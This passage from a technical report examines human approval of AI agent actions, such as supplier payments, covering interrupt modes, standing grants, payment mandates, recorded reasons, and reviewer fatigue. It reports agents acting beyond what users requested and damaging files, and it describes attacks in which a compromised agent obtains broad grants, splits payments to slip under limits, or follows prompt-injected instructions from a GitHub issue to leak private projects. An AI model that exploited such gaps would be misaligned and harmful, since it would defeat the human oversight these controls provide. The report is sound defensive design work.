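In LangChain's default mode, the reviewer's software answers several paused calls with one list, which must be in the same order as the calls. A list in the wrong order could attach Ben's 40,000 to someone else's invoice. The per-call mode matches each answer to an identifier, and LangChain recommends it for new agents.

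Rerunning a rule after the reviewer has answered can also override the answer. LangChain lets developers write a condition that decides whether a tool call needs review, and the framework evaluates it again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the framework ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. A second policy check should be able to block an action that Ben approved, but it should never allow one that he rejected.

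Frameworks differ in what they tell the agent after a reviewer changes its action. LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to change its approach and run the tool again, so an agent whose payment Ben cut to 40,000 euros might try to send the other 8,000. By default, LangChain adds a note that a human replaced the call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) instead returns the modified action to the agent as if it had been the original. For payments, the note seems better. If the agent still treats the payment as 48,000 euros, its accounts will be wrong, and the validator can stop an unwanted second payment anyway.

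Tallam also distinguishes "modify", which rewrites an action, from "narrow", which keeps the action unchanged but removes some of the agent's permissions. Removing a permission can never authorise anything new, while a rewritten action might do something nobody has considered.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets the developer's approval code change a tool's input before the tool runs. The SDK applies its deny and allow rules before it calls that code, so a company that lets reviewers edit inputs during approval should test whether its deny rules also block a forbidden value entered by a reviewer.

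These safeguards don't help if someone other than the reviewer can make the edit. Kodathala and colleagues tested how agent frameworks handle changes to a paused action, and counted edits by the approver as legitimate. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this, after the approval another party or program could also change what ran. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever values were in the saved conversation when the agent resumed, so anyone with access to that conversation could replace them. Ben's signature on the new digest provides the missing link between the edit and the person who made it.

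### Conditions in free text

"Fine if legal agrees" is a conditional approval that doesn't specify who can speak for the legal department, what they have to agree to, or how long the payment should wait. If the system records only that Ben pressed "approve", it will pay before legal has seen anything.

The validator must not let the purchasing agent read the comment, look for a message from legal and decide whether the condition holds, because the agent would then be completing its own approval. The agent might misread the message or be under an attacker's control, and it could treat a forged email as agreement.

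The validator has two safe options. It can hold the payment and ask Ben for a plain decision, or it can turn his comment into a rule that ordinary software can check. For example:

- Maria from the legal department must approve the action with this digest.
- She must answer with her own passkey.
- If she hasn't approved by 17:00 on Friday, the payment stays on hold and Ben gets a new request.

Ben then has to approve the rule, because his comment could have meant something else. A language model may help draft the rule, as long as Ben sees the final version and other software enforces it. Once he signs, the payment has a quorum of two, Ben and Maria.

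Tallam's architecture has a suitable mechanism called "defer", which lets an action proceed only if a testable condition is met before a deadline. After the deadline, the policy engine re-evaluates the action and may pause it or send it to somebody with more authority. Tallam's example is an unfinished security check on a device, but a human who receives an escalated decision can also respond with any of the design's measures, including a deferral.

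Some conditions are easy to convert into rules. "After the goods arrive" can refer to a receipt in the warehouse system, as long as the agent can't create one. "If the price is reasonable" needs a figure before it can become a rule, so the validator should return it to Ben. When a condition is met, the validator still has to check that Ben's approval hasn't expired and that he still has authority over the payment.

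The design of the card can prevent many of these cases. If the only place to comment is a box beside the "approve" button, people will write conditions in it and software will ignore them. A separate "approve on condition" button with a short list of supported conditions would let both reviewers and software distinguish conditional approvals from plain ones.

LangChain documents a related hazard with its "respond" option, which returns the reviewer's text to the model as a successful tool result. If Ben used that option to write "not until legal agrees", the payment would not run, but the agent might continue as though it had. LangChain tells developers to use "reject" for refusals.

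### What a standing grant must contain

A standing grant is an approval that covers later similar actions within stated limits. Suppose a cleaning company sends an invoice of about 1,000 euros every week. Reviewing each one adds little, so a reviewer could approve them in advance with these terms:

| Part of the grant | Terms |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Bank transfer, company account, cleaning company's account, euros |
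| Amount | May vary, up to 1,200 euros per payment |
| Invoice number | May vary, but must match an unpaid invoice |
| Reference text | May vary, up to 140 characters |
| Number of uses | 12 |
| Total | 12,000 euros |
| Expiry | 31 December |

The agent can spend at most 12,000 euros under this grant, because the total cap is lower than the 14,400 euros that 12 payments of 1,200 euros would add up to. The validator should compare that maximum with the reviewer's limit. Ana can approve any one of these payments, but her limit is 10,000 euros, so Ben has to sign the grant. If the validator compared only the 1,200 euros for a single payment with her limit, Ana could release any amount by approving enough uses in advance.

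Each time the agent uses the grant, the validator checks that the fixed fields match, that the other fields are within their bounds, and that the grant has at least one use and enough money left. It also checks that Ben still has the authority he had when he signed. It then deducts the use and the amount in one indivisible step, before the payment runs. AESP reserves money from its budgets in this way. It does not return the money once a signed transaction has left the system, because the agent could still send that transaction.

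Several grants together can allow more than anyone intended. AESP approves an action if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so the loosest matching policy sets the limit. Two grants of 12,000 euros each would let the agent pay the cleaning company 24,000, and preventing this requires a limit that applies across all grants. ASU's default settings require a fresh approval once a user's agents exceed five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, and no grant can take the place of that approval. A scripted agent that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time with this kind of overall limit switched off and never with it on.

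Trusted software should write the grant, because the agent would benefit from vague terms. In Anthropic's toolkit, "approve and remember" returns a suggested rule, and later calls that match it skip the prompt. Letta, another agent platform, gives the reviewer a list of suggested permissions and receives the identifiers of the ones they choose. Either approach can work if the reviewer can see which later actions will match, which a button labelled only "always allow" doesn't show.

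A reviewer should be able to revoke a grant with one tap, since revoking only takes permission away. But when an owner freezes an agent in AESP, the system only stops signing for it. Transactions already signed and spending allowances already set up on the payment network remain valid until someone cancels them there. A company can avoid most of this problem by keeping the grant in its own validator, checking it at every use, and never giving the agent a token that works elsewhere.

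### ASU grants, AP2 mandates and the Agent Authenticator

Three recent designs let a person sign permissions in advance. ASU offers an "allow similar" box on the approval card. Google's payment protocol, AP2, uses signed permissions called mandates. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes mandates that limit what an agent's credentials can do at services such as GitHub.

| | ASU grant | AP2 open mandate | Agent Authenticator mandate |
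|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One tool in one session | Purchases made while the user is away | One agent credential at named services |
| What stays fixed | Every value that the grant does not free | A payee or currency set in the mandate | The permitted services and types of action |
| What may vary | Amount up to a cap, text up to a length | Purchases that meet the signed constraints | Anything within the permitted actions |
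| Uses and total | Caps on both | A budget that the integrator must add up | Neither is a listed field |
| Evidence | Simulated attacks and a formal model | Attacks on the constraint checks | Design only |

An ASU grant is the narrowest of these. The gateway builds it from the action the reviewer just approved, and recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. Kodathala and colleagues proved in their formal model that a payment under a grant goes to the approved recipient for no more than the approved amount, under the same three assumptions as their other results. The limit on the number of uses holds without those assumptions. The proof doesn't cover free text, so an agent could still put something harmful in a message the grant lets it write. Since a grant lasts only one session, ASU would need a longer-lived version to cover weekly invoices.

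In AP2, a user who is present signs the contents of a particular shopping cart. For purchases made later, the user signs an open mandate with constraints. Kodathala and colleagues ran several attacks on the reference software that checks these constraints. The software rejected every attempt to change the payee, the currency or the meaning of the amount.

The budget was weaker because AP2's software treats it as a cumulative total only if the company using AP2 stores the earlier payments and supplies them at each check. When the researchers left out the earlier payments, two payments that were each below the budget both passed, so the agent could spend more than the user had allowed. An auditor should ask to see where the running total is stored. Kodathala and colleagues also cite an analysis of AP2 by Aviv and colleagues, who argue that a valid signature on a mandate doesn't guarantee that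 a purchase reflects what the user intended.

Ganesan's mandate covers much more than a payment. The person reads a plain-language version of the mandate and signs it with a passkey. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys and signs requests only if the mandate permits them. The service receiving the request checks the mandate again. The mandate can also list actions that need fresh approval each time, and the person signs each of those with the passkey.

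An agent may pass some of its work to another agent if its mandate allows this. The second agent's mandate can't add services or actions, last longer than the first agent's, or accept weaker key protection. An administrator can revoke a credential, and an automatic process can revoke it when the user's company login ends or the authenticator's records show a break.

Ganesan applies the design to a 2025 incident in which hidden instructions in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish the contents of private projects. The agent had a single token that gave it access to every project the user could reach. Ganesan expects that a mandate limited to named projects would have contained the damage. This is plausible, but nobody has built or tested the full system.

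For supplier payments, the missing caps on number of uses and total spending matter most. Without them, an agent could pay far too much while taking only permitted actions. A company could use such a mandate to set the outer limits on what the purchasing agent can do, then issue payment grants within those limits, each with its own cap on total spending.

### Grants help careful reviewers and hurt careless ones

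Kodathala and colleagues found that the "allow similar" button changed how often simulated reviewers let through an attack in which an agent tried to extend a permission to a new recipient.

| Simulated reviewer | Attack success without grants | Attack success with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but misses some differences | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Approves without reading 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

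Without grants, the payment to the new recipient appears on an ordinary approval card, and the reviewer who reads the main fields sometimes overlooks the change. A grant fixes the recipient, so software detects any change. The careless reviewer does worse with grants because, as the researchers explain, carelessly approving a grant also approves its later uses.

In the cleaning invoice example, suppose an attacker controls the agent and requests payments of 1,200 euros each to the attacker's account. The reviewer approves without reading 30% of the time and otherwise refuses, and the company stops the agent after the first refusal. If every payment needs its own approval, the average number that get through is 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ and so on, or about 0.43, for an average loss of about 510 euros. If the agent instead requests a grant for 12,000 euros to that account, one careless approval is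 enough, so the average loss is 30% of 12,000, or 3,600 euros, about seven times as much.

The measured rates are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Each comes from 20 trials, and for the more attentive reviewer, successful attacks fell from four to none, which could be chance. The rates without grants also largely repeat the error rates that the researchers assumed. The experiments don't show whether grants make people more careful by reducing the number of requests they receive. The researchers looked for this effect in a separate simulation of tired reviewers, but none of its tasks involved repeating a similar action, so the grants were never used.

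Until somebody tests grants with real reviewers, a company should make grants hard to create by accident. Ben could approve the first cleaning invoice on one card and the grant on a second card that shows the recipient and the full 12,000 euros at the top. The card for a large one-off payment, such as the 48,000 euros, shouldn't offer a grant.

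## Requiring a reason for the decision

Suppose the company requires reviewers to record a reason for approving or rejecting any payment above 25,000 euros. Ben's approval of the 48,000-euro payment has passed every other check, but it won't count until he records his reason.

The company might require a reason to make Ben think before he decides, to give auditors something to check afterwards, and to discourage him from approving casually. A reason can serve one of these purposes and be useless for another. Ben might think hard about the payment but write only "fine", which gives an auditor nothing to check. Or he might copy the invoice number into the box without opening the invoice, which helps the auditor even though Ben hasn't checked anything. The rule's effect on casual approval probably depends on whether Ben expects anyone to read his reasons.

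### Software can write a good reason

A reason doesn't show who wrote it. The purchasing agent has read the invoice, and its language model can produce a convincing explanation in seconds, probably with more detail than Ben would type. The validator should therefore never relax an identity or authority check because the reason is good. For example, it should still reject Ana's approval of a payment above her limit, however well she explains it.

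The company can tie the reason to Ben's approval by including it in what his passkey signs. In Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, that would mean adding one more field, r, to the challenge:

r = SHA-256(canonical JSON of {salt, reason})

The salt is a random value that the gateway stores with the reason. Without it, anyone who saw r could recover a short reason by hashing likely guesses. Once Ben has signed the challenge, rewording his reason or attaching it to another payment invalidates the signature. The signature shows that Ben's key was used to approve these words along with the payment, but he could still have pasted them from the agent's explanation.

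Google similarly links the reason to the approval when its own staff want to see a customer's data. When a customer signs an approval, the signed request includes the reason for access, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. The party requesting access gives that reason, whereas Ben gives his as the approver. A company may want both.

### Five ways to ask for a reason

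The simplest rule is a minimum length, such as 20 characters. "Looks fine, approved." passes with 21 characters, though it could describe any payment. "Contract C-318, invoice 2026-1187, goods received 2 October" also passes, and gives an auditor three facts to check. The rule doesn't separate specific reasons from generic ones, and it would block "Duplicate invoice", which has only 17 characters but is a complete reason for rejecting a payment.

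Reason codes are a fixed menu, with options such as "matches contract", "advance payment" and "correction". They are quick to use and easy to count, so an auditor can list every advance payment in a year. They can also be used to route requests, for example by sending every advance payment to Chloe as well as Ben. However, Ben can pick whichever option is at the top, and people in a hurry will tend to choose any catch-all option.

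A ticket reference points to a record in another system, here a purchase order. In its guidance on limiting access, Google contrasts a reference validated by software with a random number typed to satisfy a pattern check. For the supplier payment, the gateway would confirm that the order exists, is still open, names this supplier and covers 48,000 euros. It should also confirm that neither Ben nor the agent created the order. Of the five forms, a ticket reference is the strongest for an auditor, but it doesn't show that Ben read the order. If the gateway can find the order without his help, it may as well do so and ask him only about payments without an order.

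Structured questions ask about particular facts. Ben might have to enter the contract number, say how the company confirmed delivery, and state whether the supplier's bank account has changed since the last payment. The answers should not appear on the approval card, because he would copy them from there. If the card omits the contract number, for example, he at least has to open the contract to find it.

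In the last form, Ben records his view before he sees the agent's recommendation. The gateway shows him the invoice, the contract and the delivery record, and he enters how much the company owes. The gateway then shows him the trusted card with the agent's figure. If Ben entered 40,000 because some goods are missing, the mismatch with the agent's figure is visible before anyone pays. Someone who writes a reason after deciding may only be defending the decision, and recording a view first makes that harder. This form takes the longest, so it suits a few large payments.

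| Form | What Ben provides for the 48,000 euros | What the validator can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | At least 20 characters | The length | Empty phrases pass |
| Reason code | "Matches contract" | That the code is on the list | Ben picks the default |
| Checked ticket | A purchase order number | Supplier, amount and status of the order | Ben cites an order he hasn't read |
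| Structured questions | Contract number, delivery, account changes | Each answer, against company records | Ben copies the answers from a colleague |
| View before recommendation | The amount he thinks is due | Whether it matches the agent's figure | Ben copies the total from the invoice |

### What doctors record when they override an alert

When a doctor orders a medicine, the hospital's prescribing software may warn of an allergy, an unusual dose or a harmful combination. For years, many of these systems have required doctors who override the alert and continue with the order to give a reason.

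*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers every medication-related alert at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million alerts, or 95%. The software required them to choose a reason from a menu, but one of the options was "no overridden reason selected", and they chose it 37.7% of the time. In another 43.3% of cases they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a doctor approved the override. The records therefore give no explanation for 81% of the overrides.

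The doctors could also type a reason, and did so 13,461 times. About 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh". Some of the readable ones attributed the decision to somebody else, for example "allowed by doctor". A minimum length would have blocked the single letters, but the doctors could have met it by repeating a letter.

A decision can be right even if the reason given for it is empty. Two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. Their sample heavily overrepresented rare types of alert, so this figure doesn't apply to all 4.2 million overrides. But it suggests that many doctors had sound reasons and saw no point in recording them.

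A reason that looks complete can also be false. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared recorded reasons with patients' notes at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often, 496 in all. They judged 338 of these appropriate and checked whether the notes supported the reason.

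| Recorded reason | Overrides checked | What the notes showed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | 121 | Monitoring followed 43 of the overrides (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | 35 | 21 (60%) got the adjustment or suitable monitoring |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | 78 | 63 (81%) had taken both drugs for long enough |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 70 (88%) had a possible reason in the notes |

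The notes contained a possible reason for blank explanations more often than users kept their promises to monitor. The comparison is loose because finding a possible reason is easier than keeping a promise, and because the study deliberately chose the heaviest users of the override button. Still, an auditor who investigated only the blank explanations would have missed the promises that weren't kept.

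The weakest reasons in the study were promises to do something later, which are common elsewhere too. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a blood pressure alert, the doctor's reason for 650 of 742 overrides (88%) was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. "Will monitor" is also among the most common reasons in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies.

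If Ben writes "will confirm the new account with the supplier", the validator should treat this as a condition for payment rather than a reason to pay now, and hold the 48,000 euros until somebody records the confirmation.

### Does having to explain change the decision?

The best evidence comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections that the drugs can't treat. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested several ways to reduce this, including one called accountable justification. The trial randomised 47 practices as whole units, according to a US government summary with the same title (AHRQ, 2017).

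An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, describes how the prompt worked. When a doctor started to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline and requested a written justification. It warned that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor wrote nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

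*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that, in the larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with this prompt than without it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1 points). The pilot had found no significant effect, but the confidence interval for its odds ratio (0.42 to 2.29, where 1 means no difference) was too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

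The trial doesn't show that writing made doctors think more carefully. The prompt combined a guideline, a request for text, an audience and an embarrassing default, and any of these could have produced the result. A doctor might also have cancelled the prescription to avoid typing. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, gives another explanation, that asking for a justification signals that antibiotics are not recommended.

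The audience for the reason may matter most. Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) reports that comparing doctors with their peers also reduced inappropriate prescribing, while an alert that suggested alternatives had no significant effect. Only the two methods that reduced it had a social element. This is suggestive, but a significant result for one method and a non-significant result for another don't prove that their effects differ.

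So the trial supports requiring a reason as a way to discourage casual approval, provided that colleagues will see the reason. It provides little evidence on whether giving a reason makes people think. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for a planned trial of the same kind of prompt on risky opioid prescriptions. That trial should show whether the effect extends beyond antibiotics.

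### Reasons for emergency access

Many hospitals offer break-glass access to patients' records. The usual safeguards, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, are a mandatory justification, an automatic log entry and a later review. The justification matters more here than in ordinary access, because nobody else has approved it beforehand.

These safeguards work only if emergencies are rare. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of all users had used such self-authorisation, opening about half of 100,000 patient records. If staff wrote one reason for each record opened this way, auditors would have about 50,000 reasons to read, and staff would soon learn that nobody was reading them.

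For an emergency payment, the company could accept a short reason code at once and require a full explanation by the next working day. Someone other than the payer should then read every explanation, which is realistic if there are only a few each year.

### How far the medical evidence applies to agents

Doctors in Riyadh left 81% of their reasons empty, but that is no reason to expect the same of Ben. Their software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and most warned of a duplicate drug. A finance manager who has to explain three large payments a day has more time for each and more reason to take the request for an explanation seriously.

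Ben's task also differs in that he is judging an action an agent proposed, while a doctor who overrides an alert is defending their own order. Ben may know less about the action than the doctor knows about the patient, and he can copy the agent's explanation. The doctors in these studies had no language model to supply a reason, so copied text could be a bigger problem for agent approvals than it was for them.

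The antibiotic result may not apply to supplier payments. The trial targeted prescriptions that were already inappropriate under guidelines, so almost any reduction was an improvement. Most supplier payments are legitimate, so a rule that makes people approve fewer of them could mainly cause late payments. If the company requires a reason for approving but not for rejecting, as the antibiotic prompt did, it encourages Ben to reject whenever he is busy. It would be fairer to require a short reason for both.

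The weaknesses of the forms are likely to carry over to the approval of agent actions. Menus with an empty option will collect empty answers, free-text reasons will get worse if nobody reads them, and reviewers will often break promises they give as reasons.

### Rules in privileged-access products

Products that grant temporary administrator rights have similar rules. In Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management, someone eligible for a powerful role has to activate it before using it. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* lists separate settings that require a business justification, a support ticket number and another person's approval. The product doesn't check the ticket number against any ticketing system, so an invented number would pass. An auditor who sees "ticket required" in this product's settings should check a sample of the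 numbers by hand.

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes separate settings for requiring a reason from the requester and from the approver, so a company can require both. Requiring the approver's reason is optional, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, and a company can also allow service accounts, which are accounts for software, to act as approvers. A program could then both approve a request and write the justification for it.

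With Key Access Justifications, Google's systems attach a reason code to every use of a customer's enrolled encryption key. In some configurations, the customer can set a policy that allows or denies the use depending on the code. For instance, a customer could permit routine use of its own data but refuse access for Google's troubleshooting.

Empty codes are hard to avoid. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* includes one for cases where no reason is available, which some logs display as a blank, another for services that can't supply reasons, and a catch-all for when a technical fault prevents a more precise code. Google recommends allowing the catch-all because denying it could cause an outage. That is sensible for keeping a service running, but a company that uses a similar code for payments should hold any payment with that code until a person has looked at it.

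HubSpot, which makes software for managing customer relationships, has gone further and generates most of the explanation automatically. Its employees make about 5,500 requests a day for temporary access to customers' accounts. Software checks each request against more than 40 rules, such as whether the employee has an open support ticket for that customer, and approves about 5,100. The log records which rule granted access and the number of the ticket that justified it.

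Such a record is much better for an auditor than free text, since the software has already checked the facts in it. HubSpot can also count how often people rely on each rule. In its first annual review, it found three rules that were too permissive and two that it could remove. But a machine-generated reason can't make an employee think. The account also comes from the company that built the system, and it includes no measurement of how much misuse the rules prevented.

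Guidance specific to agents is less detailed. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging the reviewer's rationale with every decision but sets no test for it, so "Looks fine, approved." would be enough. It also recommends including the agent's reasoning in the request, which the reviewer could paste in as their own rationale. The validator could compare the two texts and send Ben's reason back if most of it matches the agent's.

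### Grading reasons with a language model

A language model could read each reason and reject the empty ones. This should work reasonably well for vague reasons such as "Looks fine, approved." Reasons that are specific and fluent but wrong are harder to catch, for example one that cites a contract with a different supplier.

*CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a comparable problem. It contains 1,199 review comments on proposed software changes, 764 technically correct and 435 wrong. Sixty-five of the wrong comments are real mistakes by human reviewers. The researchers made the other 370 from correct comments by reversing a claim, swapping the name of a piece of code, or attaching the comment to the wrong place. Three experts confirmed each altered comment was wrong. The reason given for a payment can have similar faults, such as a wrong contract number or a true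 explanation copied from another payment.

Each model could search the project's code for evidence before giving its verdict. The test set had 229 correct comments and 130 wrong ones.

| Model | Correct comments accepted | Wrong comments caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, trained for this task | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.7% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.1% | 12.3% |
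| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Sentinel's starting point | 87.8% | 2.3% |

All the models accepted too many comments. About 64% of the test comments were correct, but even Sentinel accepted 86%, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 accepted 95%. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit if it noticed and fixed the error while working, even if it then accepted the comment.

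Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 reasons a company collects are plausible but wrong. A grader with GLM-5.3's rates would catch about 21 of them and wrongly flag about 12 of the 900 good ones. About 8.2% of the reasons it accepted would still be wrong, compared with 10% before grading. With Sentinel's rates, the figure would be about 6.6%. The grader's acceptance of a reason would therefore add little to an auditor's confidence in it.

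A flag is more informative. Of the comments GLM-5.3 flagged as wrong, 90% were wrong, compared with 94% of those Sentinel flagged. These figures would be lower in a company where fewer reasons were wrong. In the example above, about 64% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct, which is still enough to justify a second look by a person.

Code comments differ from approval reasons, and most of the errors in the benchmark are artificial. Checking a payment may also be easier, because the contract, invoice and amount are in structured records, while a claim about code can depend on the whole project. But ordinary software can compare those records without a language model. The company could have the validator check the contract number and amount, and use a model only to flag vague or odd text for a person. The model should never be able to approve a payment or fill in a missing reason.

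### Delay, copied text and sensitive data

If each of HubSpot's 5,500 daily requests required a reason, and each reason took one minute to write, employees would spend a total of about 92 hours writing reasons every working day. Automatic checks save most of that time but can cause delays. One of HubSpot's rules took several seconds to run, long enough to hold up support staff during a live call, until engineers rewrote it. Google warns that checking tickets may require extra software and new procedures for support staff.

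Waiting for a person takes even longer. In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, an immediate request expires if nobody decides within 24 hours, according to *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*. If Ben sends a payment back to Ana to ask for a better reason and she is away, the supplier may be paid late. The company should require reasons only where someone will use them, such as for large payments, new suppliers and changed bank accounts.

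People who have to write the same kind of reason every week will copy the last one. The validator can detect this by comparing new reasons with old ones, but it shouldn't reject every match. The cleaning company's invoices are due for the same reason each time, so forcing Ben to reword it would waste his time. A repeated reason is more suspicious if it still contains last month's invoice number. For routine payments, a standing grant or a reason code is better than free text.

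With a free-text field, Ben may also enter information that doesn't belong in a log, such as that the supplier is close to insolvency or that an employee's illness delayed the payment. Reference numbers and reason codes reveal less, so the form should use them where possible and warn Ben who can read what he types. The purchasing agent shouldn't have access to past reasons, because it could learn from them which explanations Ben accepts.

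Restricting access too much would remove the audience that seems to have mattered in the antibiotic trial. A reasonable compromise is to show the reason to Chloe and the auditors but not to the whole finance department. Ben would then know that two or three people who understand payments may read it, which is probably a better incentive than a minimum length would be.

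## When every check passes and the decision is still wrong

Suppose Ben approves the 48,000-euro payment on his enrolled phone. The amount is within his limit, the card he sees is accurate, and he records a reason. The validator accepts his response and the bank pays. A week later the company learns that the supplier never delivered the goods. The approval was genuine, but Ben made a bad decision because he hadn't opened the delivery record, which would have shown him that the goods hadn't arrived.

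Ben might have been tired, or in a hurry because the supplier was threatening to stop deliveries. He might also have seen only the last step of a sequence that was harmful as a whole. The company can reduce these mistakes by changing how many requests it sends him and what each one shows.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect Ben's first decision of the day, before fatigue has built up, if he assumes that the agent has read the invoice correctly.

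Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also weakens the skills it requires. They apply what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. If the purchasing agent matches invoices to deliveries for a year, Ben may get worse at spotting a bad match. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of automation.

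Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of attention. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue could explain that decline, but about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, so most of the problem must have another cause. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer it compared with the testers.

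Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

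Yu and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, approving more of it was correct. They think the drop in comments suggests habit, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested.

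| How the system handled permission | Average requests per person | Requests for unrequested actions that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A language model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Participants set standing rules, then decided whatever the rules left open | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The language model passed all 7 unrequested actions on to people, who still approved nearly half of them. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because it covers only actions that participants had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of that group later. Participants may also have been happy with some of the unrequested actions. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 approved a public post about the trip. People reported feeling in control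 under all three arrangements, so a company can't rely on its reviewers to notice that they are letting too much through.

### Pressure to approve

A reviewer often wants the action to happen. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who uses an agent to get work done usually has to supervise it too. Ben wants the supplier paid, and each request he examines closely delays his other work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A system therefore shouldn't treat a run of approvals as evidence that Ben wants a standing grant.

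Decisions can also be very quick. In Yan's study, people who decided on all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait between a change being submitted and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. They suspect a growing backlog, which would leave less time for each review.

Some people avoid the pressure by switching approval off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had blanket approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

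The company can reduce the pressure on Ben by letting him leave a payment on hold or pass it to Chloe, and by not judging him on how quickly he answers. His card could show the invoice's due date, so he doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that a payment is urgent. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, so Ben would know where a mistake would cost the most.

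Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotation, along with rechecking long runs of approvals and showing each reviewer's approval rate beside the defects found later. Neither paper tests these remedies. Rotation would be difficult at Ben's company because only he and Chloe can approve 48,000 euros.

Pressure from a senior colleague is harder to deal with, because separation of duties can't prevent it. If Chloe tells Ben to approve a payment she requested, he needs a way to report this to someone outside her control, such as an auditor.

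### The effect of repeated requests

Suppose Ben mistakenly approves 2% of the harmful requests he sees. If his decisions are independent, the chance that he approves at least one of n such requests is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If errors are independent, a reviewer who is right 98% of the time has about a 6% chance of making at least one error over three requests, and about a 64% chance over 50. Such a reviewer therefore gives little protection against an agent that can keep asking.

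The 64% only illustrates the risk, because real decisions aren't independent and the true figure depends on the reviewer. If fatigue raises Ben's error rate steadily from 2% to 10% over the 50 requests, the chance of at least one mistake exceeds 95%. But if the 2% is an average over one reviewer in 50 who approves everything and 49 who never make a mistake, an agent that sends 50 requests to a randomly chosen reviewer has a 2% chance of success, the same as if it had sent one.

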